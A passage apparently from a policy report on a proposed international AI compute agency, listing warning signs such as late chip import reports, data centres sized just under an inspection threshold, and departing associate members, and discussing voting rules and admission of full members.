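| Associates' chip import reports arrive late or stop | The duties cost more than the benefits are worth | One ministry has lost its only specialist |
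| Many new data centres hold just under 5,000 H100-equivalents | Companies or governments are dodging inspections | Local electricity grids cannot supply larger sites |
| Several associates give notice in the same year | Another body has made a better offer | A recession has cut their budgets |

Poor attendance would also make standards harder to pass. The rule requires 27 of all 40 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If ten states stay away, a standard needs 27 of the remaining 30 votes, and four states can block it. WAICO's rule of counting only those present would avoid this, but fewer states could then decide for everyone.

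The loss of a frontier full member would be the most urgent sign. The agency could still inspect that state's large sites, but it would lose the state's larger fee and any duties that apply only to full members. The remaining frontier states would wonder why they were still paying that fee and accepting those duties. The members should find out within months what the state disliked, without waiting for the four-year review.

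An associate that lends evaluators from the first day cannot apply for a full seat until the fifth year, so a lack of promotions before then doesn't show whether the route to full membership works. If three or four qualified associates apply in the fifth year and full members reject them all without naming a condition they failed to meet, the full members could lower the number of votes needed for admission from 9 to 7.
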